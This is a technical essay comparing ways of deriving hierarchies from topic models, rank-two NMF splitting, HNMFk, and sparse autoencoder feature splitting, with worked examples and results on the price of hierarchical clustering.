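The score depends on the top words of the leaf and its two potential children. Kuang and Park give the example of a leaf whose top words are "shares", "stock", "company" and "common". One potential child begins with "acquisition", "unit", "terms" and "undisclosed", and the other with "shares", "stock", "common" and "stake". The children divide the leaf's vocabulary between takeovers and shareholdings, so the leaf should score well. If both children began with "shares" and "stock", the leaf should score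 badly.

To turn this into a number, the program ranks all m words in the vocabulary three times, by their weight in the leaf and in each of the two children. A word in place i of the leaf's list, and in places i₁ and i₂ of the children's lists, has a gain of

log(m − i + 1) / log(m − max(i₁, i₂) + 1).

The gain is high only for a word that is important in the leaf but very near the bottom of one child's list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the leaf's top word has a gain of 1.00 if it is near the top of both children's lists. If it drops to place 5,000 in one of them, its gain is still only 1.08, and at place 9,990 it is 3.84. The formula divides by zero for a word in the very last place of either list, so a program needs a special rule for that case.

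The program then scores each child. It adds up the gains in the child's word list, dividing the gain in place j by log₂ j from the second place on, so that the top words count most. It divides this total by the highest total that any ordering of the same gains could reach, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Kuang and Park call this score mNDCG because it is a modified version of normalized discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search-engine rankings. The leaf's score is the product of its two children's scores.

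Because the two children's scores are multiplied, the product is high only when both scores are high. If one child repeats the leaf's topic and the other consists of unrelated oddities, the second child's top words were unimportant in the leaf and have low gains, which lowers the product.

The program splits the leaf with the highest score, but first it checks for outliers. It treats the smaller child as a set of outliers if the larger child has at least nine times as many documents and the smaller child's score is below every positive score among the current leaves. It then sets those documents aside and tries to split the rest again. If a later attempt succeeds, the program drops the documents it set aside from the tree, so the leaves don't always cover the whole collection. After three failures, it puts all the documents back and never splits that leaf. Kuang, Drake and Park found that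 without this check the tree ended up with many tiny leaves that matched no important topic.

Splitting stops either at a maximum number of leaves or when no leaf scores above a threshold, and the user sets whichever is used. The claim that nobody has to specify the number of groups therefore holds only for the threshold, and the experiments used the maximum. Still, the maximum matters less than K does in a flat model, because raising it from 20 to 40 extends the same tree, whereas a flat model with 40 topics has to be fitted from scratch. Branches can also differ in depth. Hierarchical LDA, the best-known probabilistic alternative, requires the user to fix one depth for all branches.

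### Speed and agreement with known classes

Kuang and Park tested the method on five data sets:

| Data set | Documents | Known classes | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters-21578 (news) | 7,984 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 18,221 | 20, in three levels | 20 |
| Cora (computer science papers) | 29,169 | 70 | 5 |
| RCV1, labelled part | 496,756 | 40, in five levels | 5 |
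| RCV1, full | 764,751 | none | 5 |

On the full RCV1 collection, building the tree took about 7 minutes on a machine with two quad-core processors, compared with 6.5 hours for flat NMF. Most of this speedup came from the two-way splits. With an older, general solver, the same tree procedure took 12.5 minutes, which is still about 30 times faster than flat NMF. The special solver made it less than twice as fast again. On the two smallest collections, the special solver had a larger effect and cut the time to about a third. *Hierarchical rank-2 NMF*, the software's page, reports that the method is about 20 times as fast as LDA, with comparable quality.

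Kuang and Park measured the tree's quality by treating the leaves after each split as a flat list of groups and comparing them with the known classes. They used normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the groups are unrelated to the classes and 1 when the two divisions are identical. The tree generally agreed with the classes better than flat NMF did, especially at the finer levels of the known hierarchies. The splitting procedure alone doesn't explain this advantage, because the same procedure with k-means, a standard clustering method, performed poorly in most cases and often produced very unbalanced groups.

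The results for word coherence are less clear. No method was consistently good when the number of topics was small. When it was large, the tree had the highest word coherence on three of the five data sets. Kuang and Park write that more study is needed to understand the benefits of each method on this measure.

These experiments show that repeated splitting finds good groups quickly, but they provide much less evidence that the tree itself is right. Each comparison treats the leaves as an unordered list, so a tree that put hockey next to cryptography and far from baseball could score as well as one that put the two sports together. Cora came with a hierarchy, but Kuang and Park ignored it because closely related topics, such as natural language processing and information extraction, were in different branches.

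They also removed every document with more than one label from Reuters-21578 and the labelled part of RCV1. This was necessary for the measure, but it excluded the documents hardest to place in a single branch.

On the labelled part of RCV1, flat NMF and the tree often matched the known classes best at different numbers of topics. This result bears directly on whether the tree is a property of the data. Kuang and Park conclude that the two methods "tend to interpret a data set in different ways".

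The first shortcoming Kuang and Park list is hard assignment, which places each document in only one branch at each split and discards its smaller membership. A report on taxes for a new stadium might have memberships of 0.51 in sport and 0.49 in politics. The split would place the whole report, including its words about taxes, in the sport branch, and no later split in the politics branch could use it. Kuang and Park suggest that a more flexible method would keep the smaller membership.

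### Where to cut and what to split next

Hard assignment is easier to defend for the data that Gillis and colleagues study. A hyperspectral image records the light from each pixel at 100 to 200 wavelengths instead of the usual three colours. Pixels correspond to documents, wavelengths to words, and materials such as grass or metal to topics. At high resolution, most pixels show mainly one material, so it makes sense to put each pixel in one group.

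Gillis and colleagues follow the same plan as Kuang and Park but place the cut differently. Kuang and Park assign each document to the topic in which it has the larger membership, which means cutting where the first topic's share of the two memberships is one half. Gillis and colleagues found that this often separates materials badly. An image usually contains more than two materials, and the pixels of a third may lie midway between the two topics, so a cut at one half would divide them.

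They therefore look for a cut that leaves two groups of similar size and has few pixels close to it. If F is the fraction of pixels whose share is at or below the cut, and G is the density of pixels within 0.05 of the cut on either side, they choose the cut that minimises

−log(F(1 − F)) + exp(G).

Suppose 40% of pixels have a share near 0, 40% have a share near 1, and the remaining 20%, which are a third material, are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. A cut at 0.5 divides the pixels equally but splits the third material, so F is 0.5, G is 2, and the total is about 8.8. A cut at 0.3 leaves groups of 40% and 60% and has no pixels near it, so the total is only about 2.4. The rule therefore places the cut in the gap, which keeps the third material in one group.

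A document can also belong to neither topic. If each of the six documents from the previous section consists of a single word, "goal", "racket" or "vote", the best two topics under squared error are football and politics, because those subjects have the most documents. The one tennis document has no weight on either topic, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which one it joins. Real documents share enough words to make exact ties rare, but a small subject can still end up in a branch for no good reason.

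To choose which group to split next, Gillis and colleagues calculate how much the split would reduce the error when each group has a single topic. If a split divides group A into A₁ and A₂, the reduction is

σ₁²(A₁) + σ₁²(A₂) − σ₁²(A),

where σ₁² is the squared largest singular value, the part of a group's sum of squares that one topic can account for. Suppose the tennis document joined football. One topic then accounts for 3 of the sport group's 4 units, and after the split two topics would account for all 4, a reduction of 1. Splitting the politics group would reduce the error by 0, since its documents are identical. The next split therefore separates tennis from football.

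With a hundred copies of every sport document, the reduction would be a hundred times larger, and Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that their rule favours large groups. In an aerial image of a town with six materials, the program used a split to divide the grass into two groups before it separated the road from the metal. The grass covered the largest area and contained two slightly different kinds. When a person chose which group to split at each step, the same two-way method separated all six materials, and the average error of the recovered spectra fell from 8.9% to 6.6%.

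Even with the automatic order, the method compared well with the alternatives. On that image, the same tree procedure using two versions of k-means instead of NMF had average errors of 11.7% and 17.8%. On an image of San Diego airport, the average errors were 5.5% with NMF and 11.0% and 19.6% with the k-means versions. Gillis and colleagues warn that the results are difficult to score objectively because nobody knows the exact materials in these images.

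In simulated images with six known materials, trees of all kinds beat flat methods in almost every condition. Ordinary k-means splits were the most accurate when the light was even and there were no outliers, and NMF splits were otherwise. Each simulated pixel was at least 90% one material, which suits methods that assign each pixel to a single group. The number of materials was also an input to the program, so these tests don't show that splitting can find the right number of groups.

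Du and colleagues later compared six scores for choosing which group to split next. The rule from the image study and a variant that needs less computation often gave much lower approximation errors than the other four, including the word-list score. Both rules are designed to reduce that error directly, so the result doesn't show that their topics make more sense to a reader. Du and colleagues wanted a low error because they use the leaves to start a flat model.

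### Letting the data set the number of branches

A two-way split is awkward for a subject with three equal parts. If a sport group contains football, tennis and swimming, the first split has to leave two of them together, even if their documents are no more alike than those of any other pair. A reader may mistake the pair for a real category.

*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (Barron, 2025) describes a method called HNMFk that estimates the number of children separately for each group. It uses a procedure called NMFk, which resembles the stability test that Brunet and colleagues used on tumours. NMFk makes many copies of the table, adds a little random noise to each, and factorizes every copy at each K in a chosen range. For each K, it sorts the topics from all the copies into K clusters, each containing one topic from every copy. If K suits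 the data, the topics within a cluster are nearly identical. NMFk picks the largest K at which every cluster is tight and well separated and the topics reproduce the table well.

HNMFk applies NMFk to the whole collection, assigns each document to its largest topic and repeats the procedure inside each group. A group gets no children if it is uniform and can get many if it is varied. Barron reports 10 topics for the provisions of New Mexico's constitution and 985 for the sections of its statutes.

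*Topic Modeling and Link-Prediction for Material Property Discovery* (2025) calls the result a hierarchy "with no manual tuning", which is too strong. Splitting stops when the estimated number of topics is one or when all the documents fall in the same group, but it also stops at a maximum depth and a minimum group size that the user sets. Within a group, the search tries at most one more topic than was found in its parent, so a group whose parent had three children can have at most four, even if its documents cover ten subjects.

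Eren, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Classification of Malware Families Under Extreme Class Imbalance*, compared splitting each group into an estimated number of subgroups with splitting it in two. They sorted 388,000 malicious Windows files from nearly 2,900 families, using files with known families to label the others in the same group. Estimating the number of subgroups took 7.91 days and reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.80. Two-way splits took 2.83 days and reached 0.77.

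Even this small advantage is uncertain. Both versions could leave a file unclassified, and the scores exclude those files. Among files from families they had examples of, the slower version left 22% unclassified and the two-way version 17%, so the slower one may have skipped more of the difficult cases. Skipping files can have a large effect on the score. XGBoost, a standard classifier that labels every file, scored 0.74 on all the files but 0.80 on those the slower version classified.

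## The case for reading a tree from growing sparse autoencoders

Repeated factorization produces splits because the analyst programmed them, whereas splits appeared in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without anyone planning them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained separate SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the activations of a one-layer language model. Where a smaller SAE had one broad feature, a larger one often had several narrower ones, and they named this feature splitting.

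Their main example is base64, a code that writes any kind of data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest SAE had one base64 feature, which fired on all such strings. The middle SAE had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that it fired on strings that decoded to ordinary text. The largest SAE had many more base64 features.

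The digit feature, though odd, fits the way language models receive text, which is in fragments called tokens. Two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is unlikely to be followed by one that starts with another. The distinction therefore helps the network predict the next token. Other splits also matched differences in prediction. A broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose made "denominator" and "theorem" more likely as the next word, while a narrower one for machine learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier". Topic models can't offer this kind of evidence, because a collection of documents doesn't use its topics to predict anything.

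Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight groups with similar directions. A small dictionary has to cover each group with a single, broader feature. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large one.

### Linking features across dictionaries

To get a tree from separately trained SAEs, researchers have to decide which features of the larger SAE belong to which feature of the smaller one. The cheapest measure is decoder cosine similarity. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activation vectors, so their feature directions lie in the same space, and the similarity of directions dᵢ and dⱼ is

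cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖).

Suppose the football direction is the sport direction plus a football-specific part that is perpendicular to it and equally long. Football then has a cosine of 0.71 with sport. If tennis has the same form, and its specific part is also perpendicular to football's, then football and tennis have a cosine of 0.5.

This works only while narrow features contain some of the broad direction. Peng and colleagues compared 22 features for prefixes that begin with "a", such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between them was 0.144 in an SAE with about 33,000 features but 0.008 in one with 131,072, although the prefixes are just as closely related. They attribute the drop to the larger SAE having a separate "a" feature for the shared part. Decoder similarity can therefore miss a family when the dictionary represents its parent separately.

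Co-activation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the features' directions. Researchers run both SAEs on the same text and count how often two features fire together. Activation coverage is the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active, and it corresponds to inflow in topic alignment. The reverse share is the share of the parent's activations on which the child is also active, and it corresponds to outflow. If a sport feature fires on 100 tokens and a football feature fires on 10 of those and no others, the coverage is 1 and the reverse share is 0.1.

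Bricken and colleagues used a third measure, masked cosine similarity, which also accounts for activation strength. They calculated the cosine between the two features' activations on the tokens where the first feature fires, did the same for the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger result. If every activation in the football example has strength 1, the cosine is 0.32 on the sport tokens and 1 on the football tokens, so the masked similarity is 1. An ordinary cosine over all the text would be 0.32, which is low only because football is a small part of sport.

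Both co-activation and masked similarity work poorly for features that fire on nearly every token. A feature with the same activation on every token has a coverage of 1 with any child. *Tree SAE* (Cao and Thai, 2026) found that coverage alone often pairs features with unrelated meanings.

The rule for linking features also affects whether the result is a tree. Giving each feature in the larger SAE its most similar counterpart in the smaller one as a parent always produces a tree. Bricken and colleagues instead linked features whenever their masked similarity exceeded about 0.4, a cutoff chosen to keep the graph readable, so a feature could have several parents or none. In their mathematics and physics example, features merged as well as split between sizes, and the researchers describe the structure as "more complex than a tree".

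### Training the levels together

Separately trained SAEs won't necessarily line up neatly, even if the network's concepts form a hierarchy, because each is trained only to give a sparse description at its own size. Luo and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy should be part of the training, and their hierarchical sparse autoencoder (HSAE) provides the strongest case so far for reading a tree from feature splitting.

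They slightly overstate HSAE's novelty when they call it the first framework to learn features and a hierarchy explicitly together. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) had already combined a small SAE for general concepts, such as "dog", with specialised ones for refinements, such as breeds. HSAE has more levels, and its parents can change during training.

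It consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. All four learn to reconstruct the same activation vectors, and a feature on any level but the first can have one parent on the level above. In outline, the training minimises

Σ (reconstruction error + λ × feature activity) + ρ × parent–child mismatch,

where the sum runs over the four levels. The first part is the ordinary SAE loss. The second is the parent-child loss, which penalises a parent whose activity doesn't match the combined activity of its children, and ρ sets how much this counts. If the "week" feature fires but its parent, a general feature for time, doesn't, the loss pushes the two towards agreement. A very large ρ makes the features so rigid that reconstruction suffers.

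During training, Luo and colleagues also randomly replace a parent with its children in the reconstruction, at a rate of 5%. If the children are a poor substitute, the reconstruction error rises, so training favours children that can jointly replace the parent. As with ρ, too high a rate damages the features.

The tree changes as the features develop. Every 5,000 steps, the program compares adjacent levels and reassigns features to parents based on the similarity of their encoder vectors, the weights that determine when a feature fires. It leaves 20% of features unassigned so that features unlike any candidate parent aren't forced to have one. Using decoder similarity or co-activation instead gave almost the same final agreement between levels. This suggests that the choice of measure matters little for HSAE, but it is weaker evidence about independent SAEs, because HSAE's training pulls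 features towards their current parents.

Some of the resulting trees are easy to read. In one, a general feature for time has one child for the daily scale and another for longer periods. The daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as morning and afternoon. The branch for longer periods has one feature for adverbs and another for weeks. Luo and colleagues caution that these labels simplify what the features respond to, and that a child can fire when its parent doesn't.

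### HSAE against trees inferred afterwards

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained independent SAEs of the same four sizes and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule. They used activations from Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's somewhat larger Qwen3 4B.

One of their measures counts the parents for which it is wrong to predict that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for HSAE and the second is for the independent SAEs, with about 50 active features per input.

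| Network and layer | Activation coverage | Child active, given parent | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.33 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma, layer 13 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

HSAE does better in every comparison, but its training rewards agreement between parents and children, so some improvement was to be expected. More interestingly, adding the tree barely worsened reconstruction. At the largest size, HSAE explained 71.0% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 71.2% for the ordinary SAE, and its features were about as interpretable. HSAE also had less feature absorption, as did Matryoshka SAEs, another design that orders features from coarse to fine.

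A hierarchical description therefore fits the activations about as well as an unconstrained one. This counts in favour of a hierarchy, since a badly wrong structure should have made reconstruction worse. But it also means we can't tell from the fit which description is right.

The independent SAEs may be better evidence, even though they did worse. Their training did not encourage them to agree, yet in Gemma's layer 13 the supposed parent was active on 66% of the inputs that activated the child. With 50 active features out of 2,048 to 8,192, a parent picked at random would be active on 0.6% to 2.4% of inputs. The linking rule picks the most similar candidate out of thousands, so a fair baseline would be higher, but probably still far below 66%.

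Many features persist almost unchanged as the dictionary grows, as Peng and colleagues found with other networks, and part of this agreement may come from these features persisting without splitting. If a football feature appears at two dictionary sizes, the two copies will have very high coverage, but linking them adds a level to the tree without adding a distinction.

The share of a parent's activations on which a given child is active is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues treat a higher share as better, but a parent with one near-identical child can reach 1, while a parent that divides evenly among four children that never fire together can average at most 0.25. A good branching point in topic alignment can have low coherence for the same reason.

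The Qwen results are much weaker. Even with HSAE, about two thirds of a child's activations occur without its parent. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining misalignments come from their method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

They also used a language model to judge 5,000 parent-child pairs. Given passages that activate each feature, the model judged whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. It accepted HSAE's pairs more often than the baseline's. This is useful because HSAE's training doesn't directly optimise for these judgments. However, the model didn't have to identify which feature was the parent, so the test can't detect a link that runs in the wrong direction.

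Most of HSAE's advantage comes from the parent-child loss. Without it, the number of wrong predictions in layer 13 rose from 21.3 to 29.7, whereas removing the random swaps added only 0.9. Giving every feature a parent raised the number to 24.0, and fixing the tree early in training raised it to 24.2.

Luo and colleagues also tested a variant that allowed each parent at most two children. The number of wrong predictions rose to 22.8, and they infer that concepts naturally branch more than two ways. The difference is small and hard to interpret, because each level has only twice as many features as the one above. If a fifth of those features have no parent, the average parent has 1.6 children even without a limit, so the limit affects only parents that would otherwise have more than two.

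### Families within a single dictionary

A hierarchy can also appear inside one SAE. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on text embeddings, each a vector summarising the abstract of an astronomy or machine learning paper. They linked features that were often active on the same abstract, kept the strongest set of links that forms no loops, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. The resulting "feature families" typically had five to seven members, with a broad parent and narrower children.

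The method rules out loops, so it always produces a tree, and the way features fire is better evidence of a hierarchy than the tree shape. In a clean family, children should fire with their parent but seldom with one another. By O'Neill and colleagues' measure, co-activation with the parent was 7 to 12 times as high as co-activation between children in astronomy, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as high in machine learning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the work, also reports feature splitting between SAEs of different sizes.

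Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in a single SAE with 131,072 features. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Broad and narrow features can evidently coexist in one SAE, so a tree may not need several.

### SAEs and topic methods compared

The procedures differ in what each finer level can learn from, and in whether the result could have been anything other than a tree:

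| | Topic alignment | Rank-two splitting | Independent SAEs | HSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind each finer level | Whole collection | One group | All activations | All activations |
| Effect of coarse levels on fine ones | None | Earlier cuts are final | None | Levels adjust to each other |
| One document or token in several branches | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basis of the links | Shared documents or similar words | The splits themselves | Similar directions or co-activation | Similarity, reinforced by training |
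| Parents allowed | Any number | One | One or more, depending on the rule | At most one |

Independent SAEs closely resemble topic alignment, and agreement between SAEs of different sizes can count as evidence for the same reason as in topic alignment. Keeping only the best match for each feature weakens the resemblance, because it discards the other parents that topic alignment keeps in its weights.

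HSAE guarantees a tree, as rank-two splitting does, but it never divides the data. A report on taxes for a new stadium can therefore activate features under both sport and politics at every level. The levels also influence each other, so a broad feature can change to fit its child features.

SAEs and topic models are also connected mathematically. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) starts from a version of LDA that generates a document as a vector instead of a list of words. The memberships θₖ are unchanged, but each contribution from a topic is now a direction with a random strength, and the document's vector is the sum of these contributions plus noise.

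They then suppose that there are very many small contributions, that each points exactly along its topic's direction, and that the topics' total strengths are independent of one another. The activation of feature k becomes

aₖ = sθₖ,

where s is the total strength of the document. For suitable settings of the random distributions, the most probable activations for a vector x are those that minimise

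‖x − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β Σₖ aₖ, with all aₖ ≥ 0,

where the columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise and β comes from the distribution of strengths. This is the SAE loss with a penalty on total activation. If a document has activations of 3 and 1, its strength is 4 and its memberships are 0.75 and 0.25.

### Where the analogy fails

LDA has no counterpart to the strength s, which matters when we compare models of different sizes. LDA memberships sum to one, so the total mass is the same at every K, and it makes sense to ask where each unit of a topic's mass went as K changed. Fukuyama and colleagues' transport weights depend on this constant total.

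SAE activations have no such fixed total. Suppose the features "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and both fire with strength 1 on a blue square, for a total of 2. A larger SAE might have a "blue square" feature that points halfway between them and reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of 1.41. The total falls by 0.59, and none of that has gone to another feature. Dividing by the total would give memberships that sum to one in both SAEs, but they would be shares of different totals.

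The total can also grow in a larger SAE, because a sport feature can stay as it was while a football feature appears beside it, and both can fire on the same token. In LDA, football's share would have to come out of some other topic's. Every topic in a larger LDA model therefore has inflows that add up to one, even if scattered over many parents, whereas a new SAE feature may have no parent. O'Neill and colleagues found some features in their larger SAEs that had little in common with even the closest feature in a smaller one, apparently because the smaller SAE didn't cover that subject.

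Researchers often do hold the number of active features fixed, which creates a pressure to split that LDA lacks. With 50 active features per input, the average feature fires on 2.4% of inputs in Luo and colleagues' smallest dictionary and on 0.3% in their largest. The average feature therefore has to become eight times rarer, whatever the network represents. An SAE could do this by keeping its broad features and adding many very rare ones. But each broad feature counts towards the 50 whenever it fires, so a low limit favours replacing it with narrower features that also encode its information.

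Peng and colleagues saw this happen with the prefix "a". In an SAE with 512 features, one feature fired on 96% of the "ab" examples and on most of the other examples with the prefix. At 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% of the "ab" examples, while a separate "ab" feature fired on most of them. At 131,072 features, a general "a" feature reappeared and fired on 95%. The drop at the middle size disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

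Peng and colleagues also found that larger SAEs had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones, whereas the clusters from k-means became smaller. If they are right, the largest SAE, with an adequate budget, would contain the broad levels as well as the narrow ones, so a series of growing SAEs isn't a series of levels in a tree.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about large dictionaries. The argument uses the same reduction in total activation as the blue square example, where one activation of 1.41 replaced two activations of 1. When the loss penalises total activation and the number of features is unlimited, replacing a combination of features with one that points straight at the data always lowers the loss. Splitting then continues until every distinct direction in the data has its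 own feature. There is therefore no natural bottom level, and further splits don't show that the network makes further distinctions.

Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a "labrador" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature does, unless the two have the same direction. The "dog" feature is then missing because of the SAE's objective, so its absence isn't evidence that the network lacks the general concept. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no pair that broke this rule among 3,700 features, at least on the kind of text used for training.

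The two theories rest on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues assume that a finite set of true features exists, and they limit how many features can be active but don't penalise their strength. Dorrell assumes nothing about how the data arose and penalises strength, with no limit on the number of active features. The parent-child pairs that Peng and colleagues found come from an SAE with a different objective, so they don't refute Dorrell's result.

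Luo and colleagues' results give only limited support to the idea that allowing more active features would restore the missing parents. When they raised the number of active features from 50 to 100 on every level, activation coverage in layer 13 fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75 for HSAE and from 0.66 to 0.62 for the independent SAEs. However, 100 may still be too few, and coverage can fall simply because a higher limit lets in more weak activations.

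## Do good models of successive sizes nest inside one another?

Topic alignment and growing SAEs can provide evidence of a hierarchy only because separately fitted models don't have to nest. Poor fits may explain why some models don't, but even the best possible models of successive sizes can fail to nest, as an example with only six documents shows.

### Six documents on a line

Suppose six documents have seven words each, and every word is "ball" or "vote". Document 1 contains "ball" once, document 2 twice, and so on up to document 6, so the documents lie at the points 1 to 6 on a line. We group them to minimise the squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances from each document to the average of its group, as in k-means.

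The best two groups are 123 and 456. Their averages are 2 and 5, so the squared error is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 in each group and 4 in total. The best three groups are 12, 34 and 56, with a squared error of 0.5 each and 1.5 in total. No other grouping of either size does as well. Yet group 34 contains one document from each of the two larger groups, so it has two parents.

Anyone who wants a tree has to accept a worse grouping at one of the two sizes:

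| Method | Cost of two groups | Cost of three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best groups at each size, no tree | 4 | 1.5 |
| Split one of the best two groups | 4 | 2.5 |
| Merge two of the best three groups | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The top-down tree splits 123 into 12 and 3 and leaves 456 whole. Its total squared error is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5, two thirds more than the minimum for three groups. The bottom-up tree merges 12 with 34, giving a total of 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, 37.5% more than the minimum for two groups. The top-down tree is therefore the worse compromise here, although both trees look equally tidy.

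Topic alignment does detect the problem, but only weakly. With product weights, two thirds of the group 123 goes to 12 and one third to 34. All of 12 comes from 123, but only half of 34 does. The refinement score of 123 is therefore

2 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/3,

and 456 has the same score by symmetry. The maximum is 2, so an analyst could easily accept 5/3 as high, even though one of the three finer groups has no single parent. The number of paths doesn't help either. It is 2 at K = 2 and 3 at K = 3, exactly as it was for football, tennis and politics, where the models nested perfectly.

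### The price of forcing a hierarchy

Dasgupta and Long, in *Performance guarantees for hierarchical clustering*, introduce the problem with six evenly spaced points like these, whose best groupings they call "hierarchically incompatible". They measure a grouping by its largest radius, which is the greatest distance from any point to the centre of its group. They prove that every data set with an ordinary notion of distance has a tree whose largest radius, at every number of groups, is at most eight times the smallest possible for that number.

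The proof builds the tree by starting at any point and repeatedly picking the point furthest from all those already picked. The first k picks are the centres of k groups, and every other point joins its nearest centre. If the next pick is a distance R from its nearest centre, then it and the k centres are all at least R apart. Any division into k groups must put two of these k + 1 points in the same group, so its largest radius is at least R/2. The chosen centres give a largest radius of R, which is at most twice the optimum.

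These groups still don't nest. Starting from document 1, the next centres are 6 and then 3 (tied with 4). With centres 1 and 6, document 4 belongs with 6, but it moves to 3 once 3 is also a centre.

Dasgupta and Long fix this by giving each point one permanent link. They sort the picks into levels, with each level covering distances half as large as the one before, and link every point to the nearest point on a coarser level. Cutting the links in the order of the picks produces a tree. A point may be several links away from its centre, but the limit on a link's length at least halves with each finer level. The chain is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times the limit on its longest link. Sorting distances into levels can double this limit, so the radius is at most 4R, eight times the lower limit of R/2.

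In the example, we link document 3 to 1, 4 to 3, 5 to 6, and 6 to 1. Document 2 is equally close to 1 and 3, and we link it to 1. Cutting the link between 6 and 1 gives the groups 1234 and 56, and then cutting the link between 3 and 1 gives 12, 34 and 56. The result is the tree in the table that merges two of the best three groups.

Arutyunova and Röglin (2025), in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, define the price of hierarchy as the smallest factor such that every data set has a tree whose clustering at each size costs at most that factor times the optimum. They prove that it is exactly 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, when the cost is the largest radius or the largest diameter. It is exactly 4 for the largest radius when each centre must be one of its group's points. Their method for finding a tree within the 5.83 bound is not efficient, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee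 a factor below 2.

The largest radius depends on a single outlying document, whereas topic models minimise something closer to a total over all documents. Much less is known about the price of hierarchy for totals. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the price for k-median, which minimises the sum of the distances to the centres, is at least the golden ratio, about 1.618. The best known upper bound is 16. A language model wrote programs that generated difficult data sets. The best data set reached 1.538, and the researchers then simplified and improved it by hand.

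Their construction has a very heavy point, a middle point near it, and many outlying points that are further from one another than from the middle point. When only one pair of points has to share a group, the best choice is to pair the middle point with the heavy one. When there are only two groups, it is much better to give the heavy point its own group and put all the others with the middle point. A tree can't do both, because a pair that shares a group at a fine level must stay together at every coarser level.

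Nikoleit and colleagues also define the price for a single data set:

price = min over trees of max over k of (cost of the tree's k groups) / (cost of the best k groups).

For the six documents under squared error, the best tree merges two of the best three groups. Its error with two groups is 5.5, while the lowest possible is 4, a ratio of 1.375. So for k-means in general, no tree method can guarantee errors within a factor smaller than 1.375 of the lowest possible on every data set.

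| What the grouping minimises | Price is at least | Price is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Largest radius, centre anywhere | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Largest diameter | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Largest radius, centre inside the group | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of distances (k-median) | 1.618 | 16 |
| Sum of squared distances (k-means) | 1.375 | about 3,400 |

The last upper bound comes from an efficient algorithm that Arutyunova and Röglin cite. Its guarantee is 576 times the 5.912 guaranteed by the best known efficient algorithm for flat k-means. The theory is therefore very little help in estimating how much requiring a tree might worsen the k-means objective, which is the one closest to NMF.

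All these bounds are for the worst case, and an ordinary collection may have a much better tree. They also limit only the loss of fit, and a tree can fit almost as well as the best groups while placing many documents differently. So when separately fitted models fail to nest, the analyst would have to give up some fit to get a tree, but the tree may still be good.

### Why the bounds don't carry over to topic models

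These results assume that each document belongs to one group, so they aren't theorems about LDA or NMF, which allow mixtures. Mixing can remove the conflict. If we count both words, the six documents are (1, 6), (2, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 2) and (6, 1). Counting both doubles all the squared errors but leaves the best groups unchanged. NMF can reproduce these documents exactly with two topics, such as documents 1 and 6. The memberships in the first topic are then 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and a third topic can't reduce the error.

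The clusters in the clustering example didn't nest because the method had to cut a gradual change into pieces, and the cuts for three pieces fall in different places from the cut for two. A topic model doesn't have to make such cuts. But topic models can still fail to nest when a collection can be organised in two independent ways, like the earlier reports on two subjects from three countries.

Du and colleagues observe that all of NMF's topics "typically change completely" when K changes. In the singular value decomposition, by contrast, the best approximation with K + 1 components keeps the first K and adds one. For example, take two documents, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The best single component is proportional to (1, 1) under either method. The singular value decomposition keeps it and adds (1, −1), so the first document is 1.5 times the old component plus 0.5 times the new one. NMF can't keep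 it, because the documents lie on opposite sides of (1, 1), and no single nonnegative topic can be added to (1, 1) to produce both. NMF has to replace the broad topic with two narrower ones.

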